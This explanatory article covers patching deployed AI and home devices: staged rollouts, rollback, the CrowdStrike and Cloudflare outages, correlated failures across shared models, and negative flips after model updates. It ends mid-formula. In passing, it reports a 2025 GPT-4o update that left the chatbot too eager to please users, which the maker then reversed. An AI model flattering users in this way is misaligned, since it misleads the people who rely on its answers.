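# Rapid patching of deployed AI systems: update speed and safety testing when millions of homes run the same software

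## What is an update to a deployed AI system, and how does it reach the home?

A deployed AI system is one that people already use, such as a chatbot on a phone, a voice assistant in a kitchen speaker, a thermostat that learns when the house is empty, a self-driving taxi, or a robot vacuum cleaner. An update is any change the maker makes to the system after it goes into service, and a patch is an update meant to correct a specific fault. Most updates to such products now arrive over the air, meaning through a network without a trip to a shop or workshop, and often nobody in the house notices.

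These products are learned systems, whose behaviour comes wholly or largely from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. If a vacuum cleaner mistakes a black cable for a shadow, the maker cannot simply correct a line of code, as it could with a wrong rule. It has to train the model further or work around the mistake elsewhere in the product, and then find out what else has changed.

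### Terms

Suppose the maker of that vacuum cleaner sends out a new model that recognises cables. If the robot now avoids cables but can no longer find its charging dock, the update has caused a regression, meaning that something that worked before the update fails after it. A negative flip is a regression on a single input. For example, the old model classified a particular grey rug correctly, but the new model classifies it as the top of a staircase. A latent fault is a defect that appears only after a delay or under a rare condition. For example, an error in a thermostat update released in June might not cause a failure until the first night of frost.

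Makers can look for these problems before every home has the new software. In shadow mode, the new software runs on real inputs without acting on them. For example, the old model steers a vacuum cleaner while the new one only records where it would have gone, and engineers compare the two. In a staged rollout, the maker releases the update to a growing share of homes, with a check before each step. The update might go to one home in a hundred on Monday, one in ten on Thursday and the rest a week later. The first homes to receive it are called the canary group.

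If the update causes problems, a rollback returns installations to the previous version. This also brings back any faults the update had fixed, such as vacuum cleaners sucking up cables. An operating restriction switches off or limits a function while the maker prepares a fix. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might run only when somebody is home to watch it. A recall is a formal safety correction reported to a regulator, and it may consist only of a software update.

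One household case combined the last two. The Nest Protect smoke alarm let people silence some alerts by waving an arm, but activity near the alarm during a fire could delay its sounding. The recall, announced in the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), covered about 440,000 units, and the repair was an automatic update that disabled the waving feature. Nest had received no reports of injuries.

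### The parts that can change

A maker can change several parts of a deployed AI system, and these parts differ a lot in how fast they can be changed and how much testing they usually get.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine most of what it can do. Changing them is slow. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Engineers train the model further on examples of good answers, then score its responses and adjust it to favour the higher-scoring ones. They test many small adjustments separately, combine them, and evaluate the combined model. The checks before launch include question sets on mathematics, coding and chat, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations that can block a release, and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released five major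 updates of this kind in about a year. Once a new version was ready, though, deploying it took two days.

A chatbot's standing instructions, called the system prompt, are ordinary text that the maker places ahead of every conversation. The maker can change them within minutes, without any training. When an update in April 2025 left GPT-4o too eager to please, OpenAI rewrote the instructions late on Sunday night. It began restoring the old weights only on Monday, and that took around 24 hours. Changing the instructions can also make a system worse, and testing before release can miss the problem. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a line limiting the length of answers in Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. One evaluation in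 a broader set then showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line four days after release.

Input and output filters are separate programs, usually machine-learning systems, that screen what the user types and what the model answers. The maker can retrain them between model releases. Tests have to measure both how often harmful requests get through and how often the filter blocks harmless ones, since reducing one error can increase the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 filter update for the model Claude Fable 5 cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Two months earlier, while changing other safeguards on the same model, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as it refined its filters against new threats.

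Updates to settings and data files are the fastest. A setting is a value that existing code reads, such as how long a model may reason before it answers, and a data file is a table or list that the code consults. At Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, a changed setting reaches 90% of servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). New program code had to pass a series of gates, starting with employees' own traffic, but settings did not, and neither did a data file for a machine-learning model that spots automated visitors. Cloudflare's systems regenerated that file every five minutes and sent it everywhere, as Cloudflare (2025) explained after a large outage in November 2025.

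The security firm CrowdStrike also treated code and data files differently. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), program code and machine-learning models for customers' computers went through automated tests, manual tests and a staged rollout, while data files describing new attack patterns went through an automated validator. On 19 July 2024 a bug in the validator let through a faulty file that crashed Windows computers. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but many computers stayed down for longer because withdrawing a file does not restart a machine. Both firms had based the amount of testing on the type of file, though arguably they should have based it on the harm a faulty file could do. In 2026 Cloudflare finished moving the settings and data files of its traffic-handling products to gradual release with automatic rollback.

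Maps matter for any system that moves. A map file is as easy to change as any other data file, but the driving software has to be able to read it. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, warn that a car may behave unsafely if its route planner expects the new map format but the car still has the old map. They recommend putting code, maps, sensor calibrations and models in a single release that installs completely or not at all. Before installation, checks should confirm that the formats match and that the map passes basic safety tests for its region. In practice, this means a new map has to wait until every other part of the release is ready.

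Ordinary program code gets the most established testing: review by colleagues, tests of single functions, and end-to-end tests of the whole product. It can still fail under conditions nobody tested. A bug that Anthropic shipped in Claude Code on 26 March 2026 had passed all these checks. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour and stayed in service for 15 days.

Firmware is the software stored in a device's permanent memory that makes the hardware run. Moran (2021) notes in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* that developers of small devices often compile everything into one image, so even a tiny correction may mean replacing the whole image. The maker has to test the new image on each hardware version it has sold.

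### Hosted models and software on a device

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and that they all got the same default personality. Such a model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the maker's servers and users install nothing. When the maker swaps the weights, the new version answers the next question. The change isn't quite immediate for everyone, since the GPT‑4o update took two days to roll out and 24 hours to roll back, but a correction does reach every user, including those who never heard of the fault.

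Each home's device holds its own copy of the software, and the device must be switched on, connected and sufficiently charged before that copy can be updated. The Android Open Source Project reported in May 2017 that 95% of owners of Google's Pixel phones had the latest security update after a month, against 87% for the older Nexus phones. Those figures are old, and they cover devices that people charge and carry every day. A smoke alarm on a ceiling is harder to update. The Nest update could not reach alarms that had never been connected to the home network, so CPSC had to ask their owners to connect them immediately.

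Many products combine the two. A voice assistant may run its firmware on a device in the home and its language model in a data centre, so the maker can change the model within hours but may wait weeks for the firmware to update. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe the same difficulty in cars, where a change to a map service's data format may require the vehicle's software to change at the same time.

A fast update channel also does not guarantee a fast correction. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code by changing one setting. Users soon complained that the product seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to find, then restored the old default on 7 April, nearly five weeks after the change.

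### One update, from the maker to the thermostat

Suppose a thermostat has room for two complete copies of its software, in memory areas called slots A and B. Phones use the same arrangement, which the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* documents in detail. The thermostat is running from slot A, and its maker wants to send it a better model for detecting whether anyone is at home.

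Engineers first build the package, containing the new weights, the code that prepares their inputs and interprets their outputs, and any calibrations. The maker then signs it. A digital signature is a number computed from the file with a secret key, and a device that holds the matching public key can verify that the file came from the secret key's owner and that nobody has altered it since. The package comes with a manifest, a short machine-readable description. According to Moran, the device can use the manifest and its own stored data to determine whether the signer has authority to update it, whether the package fits this model of thermostat and is newer than the installed version, and where to store the package.

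The thermostat checks a server for updates at intervals, or the server notifies it. The download may wait for a quiet hour. Before writing anything, the update program marks slot A as good and slot B as unusable, so that a power cut during the update leaves the thermostat running from A. It then writes the new software into B, reads the whole slot back, and compares its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, with the expected one. If the two match, it marks B as the slot to start from next time. The heating works normally throughout.

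The device then restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs first and selects the software to load, starts slot B. A health check verifies that the contents are intact and marks the slot successful. If B does not reach that point after several attempts, the bootloader marks it unusable and returns to A, so the thermostat keeps running the old version. Some devices keep a small recovery image with just enough function to fetch new software. Makers generally don't update the core of the bootloader, because a failed update there might leave the device unable to recover.

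These safeguards protect against a damaged file or a device that will not start, but not against a bad model. If a thermostat's new model classifies an occupied house as empty, the thermostat will still restart normally, pass the integrity check and turn the heating down. The old copy in slot A also offers only temporary protection, because the next update overwrites it.

To catch the bad model, the maker needs reports from many homes. *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* (Sanghi, 2026), by an engineer who works on industrial self-driving vehicles, describes the usual check, called a health gate. The maker sets signals, limits and observation periods in advance, and the rollout moves to the next group only if the signals stay within their limits for those periods. One signal is the restart rate. Another is processing time, because a slow model can miss its deadlines without crashing.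 If a signal crosses its limit, the rollout pauses, and the maker either rolls back or sends a corrective update. A gate can reveal smaller defects when the group includes more homes and the maker waits longer.

### Speed against testing

While the maker tests a patch, the known fault remains in every affected home. But each test the maker skips raises the chance that the patch will bring a new fault to the same homes.

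Bhattacharjee and Shi argue that infrequent updates to a self-driving fleet delay safety fixes and combine so many changes in one release that engineers struggle to tell which change caused a regression. They recommend small, frequent updates that are easy to reverse.

An outage at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025 shows the risk of updating too quickly. Staff were trying to protect customers from a weakness in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and their change went to the whole network at once. For about 25 minutes, 28% of the applications behind the network received no traffic. Two weeks later, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant change is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

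An operating restriction can ease the conflict between update speed and safety testing if the household can do without the restricted function. Nest could switch off the feature that let people silence an alarm by waving, and households with connected alarms lost only a convenience. If the fault had been in the smoke sensor, switching it off would have left those homes without a smoke alarm.

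## Why does one defect matter more when every home runs the same software?

All 440,000 Nest Protect alarms had the same flaw in their waving feature because they all ran the same software. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* defines it as the failure of several components, usually identical ones, from a shared cause such as vibration, contaminants or miscalibration. Ordinary reliability calculations can badly understate the risk because they treat failures as independent. If a pump and its backup each fail on one day in a thousand, those calculations predict that both will fail on the same day only once in a million days. But if the same technician has miscalibrated both pumps, the backup may fail whenever the first pump does.

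The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear power plants. Its first criterion covers components that have already failed and components with a deficiency that would make them fail when needed. By that criterion, a thermostat fault that only appears on frosty nights counts even in June.

### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose 10 million homes have the same thermostat, and each thermostat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any given day from a fault in that unit alone, such as a loose wire. About 100 will fail each day, with a standard deviation of 10, so the number will stay between 70 and 130 on all but about one day a year. A maker with enough staff for 150 repair visits a day would almost never fall behind.

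Now suppose a second fleet of 10 million also averages 100 failures a day, but they all come from a shared fault that occurs on one day in a thousand and stops 1% of the thermostats. Nothing may happen for years, and then 100,000 homes lose their heating on the same day. At 150 visits a day, the last household would wait nearly two years.

Even a slight correlation between homes can make the daily number of failures much more variable. If N homes each fail with probability p on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the daily total is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. In the first fleet ρ is zero. In the second it is about 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two homes, but the formula multiplies it by about 10 million. The standard deviation is therefore about 3,200, compared with 10 in the first fleet. Adding homes to the first fleet makes its daily total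 vary less relative to its size, but adding homes to the second brings almost no such benefit.

A simulation in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates how much money an operator should hold in reserve against losses caused by AI agents in finance, using a 99% safety level. A single agent requires $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, losses partly average out, so each requires only $153. If all 256 share one base model, each requires $782, which raises the group's total from about $39,000 to about $200,000. These amounts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the increase from sharing a model follows from the formula.

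A shared fault may affect homes at different times if it needs a coincidence inside one house, such as a power cut during a restart. If that happens in one of every 100,000 homes each day, an update sent to 10 million homes will cause about 100 failures a day until the maker fixes it. An update sent to only 1% of those homes will cause about one a day. Homes fail together when they also share the trigger, such as a calendar date, a cold night or the arrival of a file. In January 2016, one software fault left many Nest thermostat owners without heating at around the same time.

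When many devices fail at once, the people who deal with the failures run short of time, including some who have no connection with the product. Between October 2022 and February 2023, an Android update let people call the emergency services on many phones by pressing the power button five or more times. In May 2023 Dorset Police, in England, received 3,067 accidental emergency calls, up from 1,450 a year earlier, according to its *Police ask 999 callers to stay on the line* (2023). Each took about 20 minutes to resolve, so the control room spent over 1,000 hours on them that month, equivalent to four extra staff working every day.

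Dorset Police believed the Android update had contributed significantly to record call numbers across the country, but also cited other causes, including more visitors and warmer weather. *Android update blamed for record number of 999 calls* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reported that Google urged users to switch the feature off until it had resolved the problem. The feature had worked as Google designed it. An accidental call was a small nuisance to any single owner, and the harm became visible only in the control rooms.

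Uniform software also makes faults much easier to find and fix. Suppose the 10 million homes instead had 100 different thermostats, each in 100,000 homes and each with its own fault. There would still be about 100 events a day, but each maker would hear of only about one a day and might take weeks to recognise a pattern. The makers would also have to write, test and deliver 100 fixes between them. If every home has the same thermostat, all the reports go to one company, and one good fix repairs every thermostat it reaches.

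### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the faulty data file CrowdStrike withdrew after 78 minutes had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many organisations that run critical services used CrowdStrike. GeekWire reported that airlines were still recovering the next day.

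The fault had been in customers' computers since February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a version of its program with a new template for detecting attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Later data files would specify the patterns to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

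CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they all put a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to read the missing value. The 12 automated test cases and a stress test in March all passed. Four sets of patterns that the company sent to customers in March and April also used the wildcard and caused no trouble.

On 19 July a new file put a specific pattern in that field. The validator compared the file with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved it. On customers' computers, the program then tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20 and read memory past the end. Because this part of the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. Nobody had tested the real program with anything but a wildcard in that field. Several layers of checking had failed together, a common-cause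 failure inside the testing process.

A staged rollout would probably have stopped the file early, since the crash was immediate and obvious. But CrowdStrike staged only new versions of its program, which customers could also postpone. CrowdStrike said it released the July file based on the March stress test, the success of earlier files and its trust in the validator. Microsoft's certification programme tested each program version with the data files current at the time, so it could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

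The computers that already had the file were hard to repair. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup so that it can catch malicious software that starts before other programs. A computer with the bad file therefore crashed each time it restarted and could not simply download a replacement. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls these repeated crashes a reboot loop. Somebody had to start Windows in safe mode, a minimal version of the system, and delete the file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, this meant visiting each machine unless an organisation's administrators could automate the work. By 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows installations back online. A household whose home robot failed in this way would have no administrator to call.

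Macs and Linux machines did not crash, and neither did Windows computers that were offline during the 78 minutes. CrowdStrike now deliberately creates differences like these between computers by making each new data file pass through successive groups of them before full release, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub*.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot-detection model scores each request to a website using features, or traits, listed in a data file. In November 2025 the fault lay outside the model. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database, which gave the query that builds the file access to a second set of tables. Cloudflare explained that the query did not specify which set to use, so it began returning duplicate entries.

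The model normally used about 60 features. The software that reads the file reserves memory in advance and had a limit of 200 features. When the new file exceeded that limit, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software had no instructions for the error and stopped, so people trying to reach customers' websites saw error pages.

Engineers were updating the database gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the database, and it produced a bad file only if engineers had updated that part. Each file then went to the whole network at once, so the gradual update did little to protect the network, which repeatedly failed and recovered. Staff suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down at the same time.

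The outage also made repair harder. Most customers who weren't already logged in could not reach the control page for their websites because the login check had failed too. Cloudflare later acknowledged that its own security systems had kept some staff from the tools they needed. A maker of home devices could face a similar problem if its help line or update service depended on the failed system.

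Because Cloudflare's network was uniform, staff could fix it with a single correction once they had found the cause. They stopped the automatic files at 14:24 and sent out an earlier, good one. It could reach every server because, unlike the Windows computers in CrowdStrike's case, Cloudflare's servers could still receive a file after the failure. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

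Cloudflare was still moving customers to the newer traffic software that day, so its network was not completely uniform. The older version also failed, but it kept running and gave every request a score of zero, which wrongly marked it as automated. Customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. At 13:05 staff switched two internal services to an older version of the software, which reduced the harm while they looked for the cause.

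Both faulty updates were data files, so they skipped the staged process for program releases. CrowdStrike described its file as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". But in both cases the weakness was in program code that was already installed, and it had caused no trouble because no earlier file had exposed it. Staging a program gives little protection against a data file that arrives months later and goes to everyone at once. A home device faces the same risk if its maker stages the firmware but sends new settings or maps to every house on the same night.

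### Would different software in different homes help?

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term borrows from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like this. Suppose two firms hire from the same group of applicants. If both use the same algorithm's ranking, any error in it affects both choices. If they judge separately, their errors are less likely to coincide, so the two hires together can be better even if each firm's own judgement is less accurate than the algorithm.

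Most of this research concerns hiring and lending, and some of the disagreement depends on features of those fields. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider the objection that a shared algorithm excludes the same people from every job. They answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This is a good answer for jobs, but it doesn't apply to homes, because if a shared fault silences a million smoke alarms, no other household gets a better alarm as a result.

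They also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, since the outcomes depend directly on one ranking rather than a mixture of many. Similarly, a maker may find and fix faults more easily when it collects reports on one version of its software. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Peng and Garg's work on hiring markets, which found that a shared algorithm can help applicants find suitable matches but makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk. This finding is similar to the calculation for the two fleets.

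The case for diversity depends on weak evidence that different products fail on different occasions. In an early study, the software researchers Knight and Leveson tested programs that separate people had written to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases.

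Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

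Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. The models had different names and often different makers, but they protected applicants far less than independent judgements would have.

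Shared training data and base models may explain some of this. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found, in tests on standard datasets, that systems trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Two brands of thermostat that learned from the same recordings of household movement might therefore misjudge the same homes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern about the small number of general-purpose models behind many products, and adds that separately developed models can converge on similar ways of processing information.

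A maker that wants real diversity has to measure it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes every pair of answers in which at least one of two models is wrong and counts how many pairs contain the same wrong answer twice. Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models get wrong. The 2026 measure also reflects how often the models fail together, which matters more to a maker trying to keep its software from failing across the whole fleet at once.

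Another possibility is to combine several models inside one product. Hedden and Raghavan argue that such a combination, called an ensemble, can do at least as well as a set of separate algorithms, though they doubt whether it is practical. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same option and outvote those that were right. The problem is worse with copies of one model, because they may all fail on the same input, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that their agreement can then look like reliability. An ensemble also does nothing about a fault in the surrounding software, because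 every home would run the same ensemble.

Some researchers would nevertheless require diversity where a shared failure would do great damage. In finance, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) tentatively proposes capping the correlation between the most important institutions' models at 0.5. In its simulations, reducing the correlation from 0.7 to 0.3 lowered a risk multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08 with little loss of performance, though these figures depend heavily on the paper's modeling assumptions.

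For a maker of home devices, the drawbacks of using different models are easier to see. Suppose it puts two models into 10 million homes, half with each. A fault in one could still affect up to five million homes, more than any repair service could handle, and either model could develop a fault. The maker would have to test and correct both, so urgent fixes would probably take longer. If one model were more accurate, half the households would have the less accurate one for as long as both were in use.

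Companies can also build differences into a single product at lower cost. After its outages, Cloudflare changed its systems to reject a data file they cannot read and keep using the last good one. It also began running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a bad change reaches a small group first. A thermostat maker could add a simple rule, independent of the learned model, that turns on the heating whenever the house falls below 5 °C. Safeguards like these are also software and can fail. Cloudflare traced an outage on 20 February 2026 to a change meant to replace a risky manual process with a safer automated one.

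## Why can correcting a learned system break what already worked?

Cloudflare's engineers traced their November outage to a database query with a missing condition, and CrowdStrike's engineers traced theirs to a list that was one value too short. When a robot vacuum cleaner mistakes cables for shadows, engineers usually can't find a specific error like these to fix, because no single part of the model deals with cables.

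Most of these products use neural networks, which turn an input such as a camera image into numbers, then multiply and add those numbers in many layers. The network's weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. It uses the same weights for every image, so those that help it recognise a cable also help it recognise table legs and stairs.

An imaginary model with only two weights shows how correcting one mistake can cause another. Suppose a robot vacuum multiplies an object's darkness by 0.8 and its thinness by 0.4, adds the results, and steers around anything that scores above 1. A cable with darkness 0.9 and thinness 0.6 scores 0.96, so the robot wrongly drives over it. The charging dock, with darkness 1.0 and thinness 0.3, scores 0.92, so the robot correctly drives up to it. Engineers then train the model to avoid the cable, which raises each weight in proportion to the cable's value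 for that trait. The darkness weight becomes 0.89 and the thinness weight 0.46. The cable now scores 1.08, so the robot avoids it. But the dock now scores 1.03, so the robot avoids it too and runs out of power.

Weights of 0.7 and 0.8 would have handled both objects. Training could have found these weights if the engineers had included the dock in the examples, but they would first have had to realise that the dock was at risk. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can list everything that depends on each one.

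The same reasoning applies to a model of any size. After one small training step, another input's score changes by approximately −η(g · h), where η is the size of the step, g lists how much each weight affects the error on the training example, and h lists how much each weight affects the other input's score. The dot product g · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is zero if the two inputs depend on entirely different weights, which is rare in a network that uses the same weights for every input.

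Programmers normally guard against such damage with unit tests, which check one function of a program at a time. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) argue in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* that unit tests do not carry over to neural networks, because a network does not divide into separate functions. Engineers have to compare the old and new models' answers instead.

### Counting what an update breaks

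The usual measure of a model is its accuracy, the share of test inputs it handles correctly. But accuracy can rise while many individual inputs get worse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, therefore proposed counting negative flips directly. Their negative flip rate (NFR) is:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

N is the number of test inputs, xᵢ is one input and yᵢ is its correct answer. The term after the sum sign equals 1 if the old model was right and the new one is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

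Suppose an update raises a voice assistant's accuracy from 90% to 92%. The new model corrects mistakes on 5% of all requests (positive flips) and makes new mistakes on 3% (negative flips). If people make a million requests a day, the update fixes 50,000 of them and breaks 30,000 that used to succeed. The rise in accuracy is only the difference between the two, so the same rise could have come with no negative flips, or with as many as 80,000 a day if the old model had correctly handled every request the new one gets wrong.

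By Yan and colleagues' formula, the negative flip rate in this example is 3%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of inputs that the old model got right:

NFR = Pr[new model wrong | old model right]

This gives 30,000 out of 900,000, or 3.3%. The two rates are close when the old model was accurate but can differ widely when it was not, so a published flip rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

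Negative flips may also annoy people more than their number suggests. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) point out that users of a voice assistant notice when it suddenly misunderstands a familiar request, but notice better average accuracy only over time. If a household asks for the kitchen lights in the same words every morning, a flip on that request may make the assistant fail every morning. It will also fail in other homes that use those words.

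### Flips from retraining alone

Retraining a model can introduce new errors even if its maker changes nothing on purpose. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, whose training differed only in the random starting values of the weights. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would not improve accuracy and would cause new errors on 5.2% of the test images.

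A retrained model can fail on inputs the old one handled correctly because training can end at any of many sets of weights that have about the same average error but make mistakes on different inputs. These new failures, called negative flips, occur even when the new model is much better overall. Replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the number of errors but still caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

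Xie and colleagues found the same effect in language tasks with versions of BERT, a language model that developers adapt to tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, caused flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of inputs in four tasks. On the question-matching task, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.82% of inputs, about eight times the gain.

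An update is especially likely to flip a model's answer on inputs near a boundary between categories. A model's margin on an input is how far its chosen answer scores above the next best one. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), when margins are small, slight shifts in the boundaries can overturn answers that were correct and even confident. In the vacuum cleaner example, the dock was only 0.08 below the limit before the update.

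### Five updates to language models, and a sixth

Sheng and Lu studied updates that developers had released for open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Each model had 7 to 9 billion weights. Five of the updates were ordinary steps within a model family: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth, Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was much stronger than the old one.

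The models answered multiple-choice questions from two sets (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), solved mathematics problems from an easier set (GSM8K) and a harder one (MATH), and wrote short programs (HumanEval and MBPP), which the researchers graded by running them. Across the five ordinary updates, the new models failed on these shares of the inputs that the old ones had got right:

| Test | Negative flip rate, lowest to highest |
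|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | 10.1% to 14.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The old model had answered 1,245 of the 3,000 questions correctly, and the new one got 365 of those wrong. That is 29.3% of the questions the old model got right, the measure Sheng and Lu use, or 12.2% of all the questions, the measure Yan and colleagues use. The new model must also have correctly answered roughly 430 questions that the old one had missed.

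Some of these losses are probably less serious than they look. The old model was right on only about 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and its accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The models are also small, and the newest dates from April 2025. Larger, more accurate models might lose correct answers less often. But Qwen2.5 had already solved most of the MATH problems, 3,437 in total, and Qwen3 still got 180 of those wrong.

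Sheng and Lu then asked whether a maker could recognise a likely flip at the moment the new model answers. If so, it could send the request to a person or back to the old model. They tested several signals. Some need only one model:

- confidence, the probability the model gives to its answer
- the margin between its two best options
- attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the input

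The others compare the old and new models on the same input:

- divergence between the probabilities that the two models give to the possible answers, or to each next word
- likelihood drift, the difference in how probable the two models find the same piece of text
- representation drift, the distance between the numbers inside the two models

Each signal's score was its AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen input that did not flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The new model's confidence is easy to compute, so the main test was whether adding another signal improved on confidence alone.

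No signal worked best across all benchmarks and updates. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and margins and attention entropy rarely added anything. Confidence was weaker on MATH, where adding likelihood drift raised the score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates but barely helped or slightly hurt for the other two. Comparisons between versions helped most often on programs. For Gemma on HumanEval, confidence scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, and adding likelihood drift raised the score by over 0.2. But HumanEval produced only 10 to 17 flips per update, so a few programs could change these results. Combining several comparisons rarely did better than using the best single one.

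When Sheng and Lu tested all MMLU-Pro questions, the divergence between the two models' answer probabilities scored between 0.67 and 0.77 by one measure, and confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.63. Both scores were higher, and divergence reached 0.94 to 1.00, when they included only questions that the old model got right. But any change of answer on those questions is a flip by definition. A maker with live traffic can't limit the test this way because it doesn't know which old answers were right.

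Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the best signal depends on the form of the answer. In their account, the model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer contains most of the useful information because the answer is one decision, whereas a program can look fluent throughout and still fail because of one wrong line. This hypothesis does not explain why the best signal also varied between updates on the same task.

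Flips also occur on inputs where the old model was confident. The old model's low confidence identified flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores from 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on HumanEval, where scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. A maker that rechecks only the old model's low-confidence answers would therefore miss many flips.

Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model in three combinations of update and task. The better signal in each caught between 29% and 40% of the flips. But the old model also gave wrong answers to some inputs that the new one had learned to handle, so only one combination showed a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, which a maker could not do on the day of an update.

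### Training the new model to keep old answers

Makers can also try to prevent flips during training, most obviously by giving extra weight to the examples that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues found that this raised the flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1% on a set of plant and animal photographs.

Distillation worked better. In ordinary distillation, the new model learns to imitate the old model's outputs as well as to give correct answers, so it copies some of the old mistakes too. Yan and colleagues reduced this problem with focal distillation, which adds the following penalty for each training example:

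penalty = [α + β · 1(old model right)] × D(new, old)

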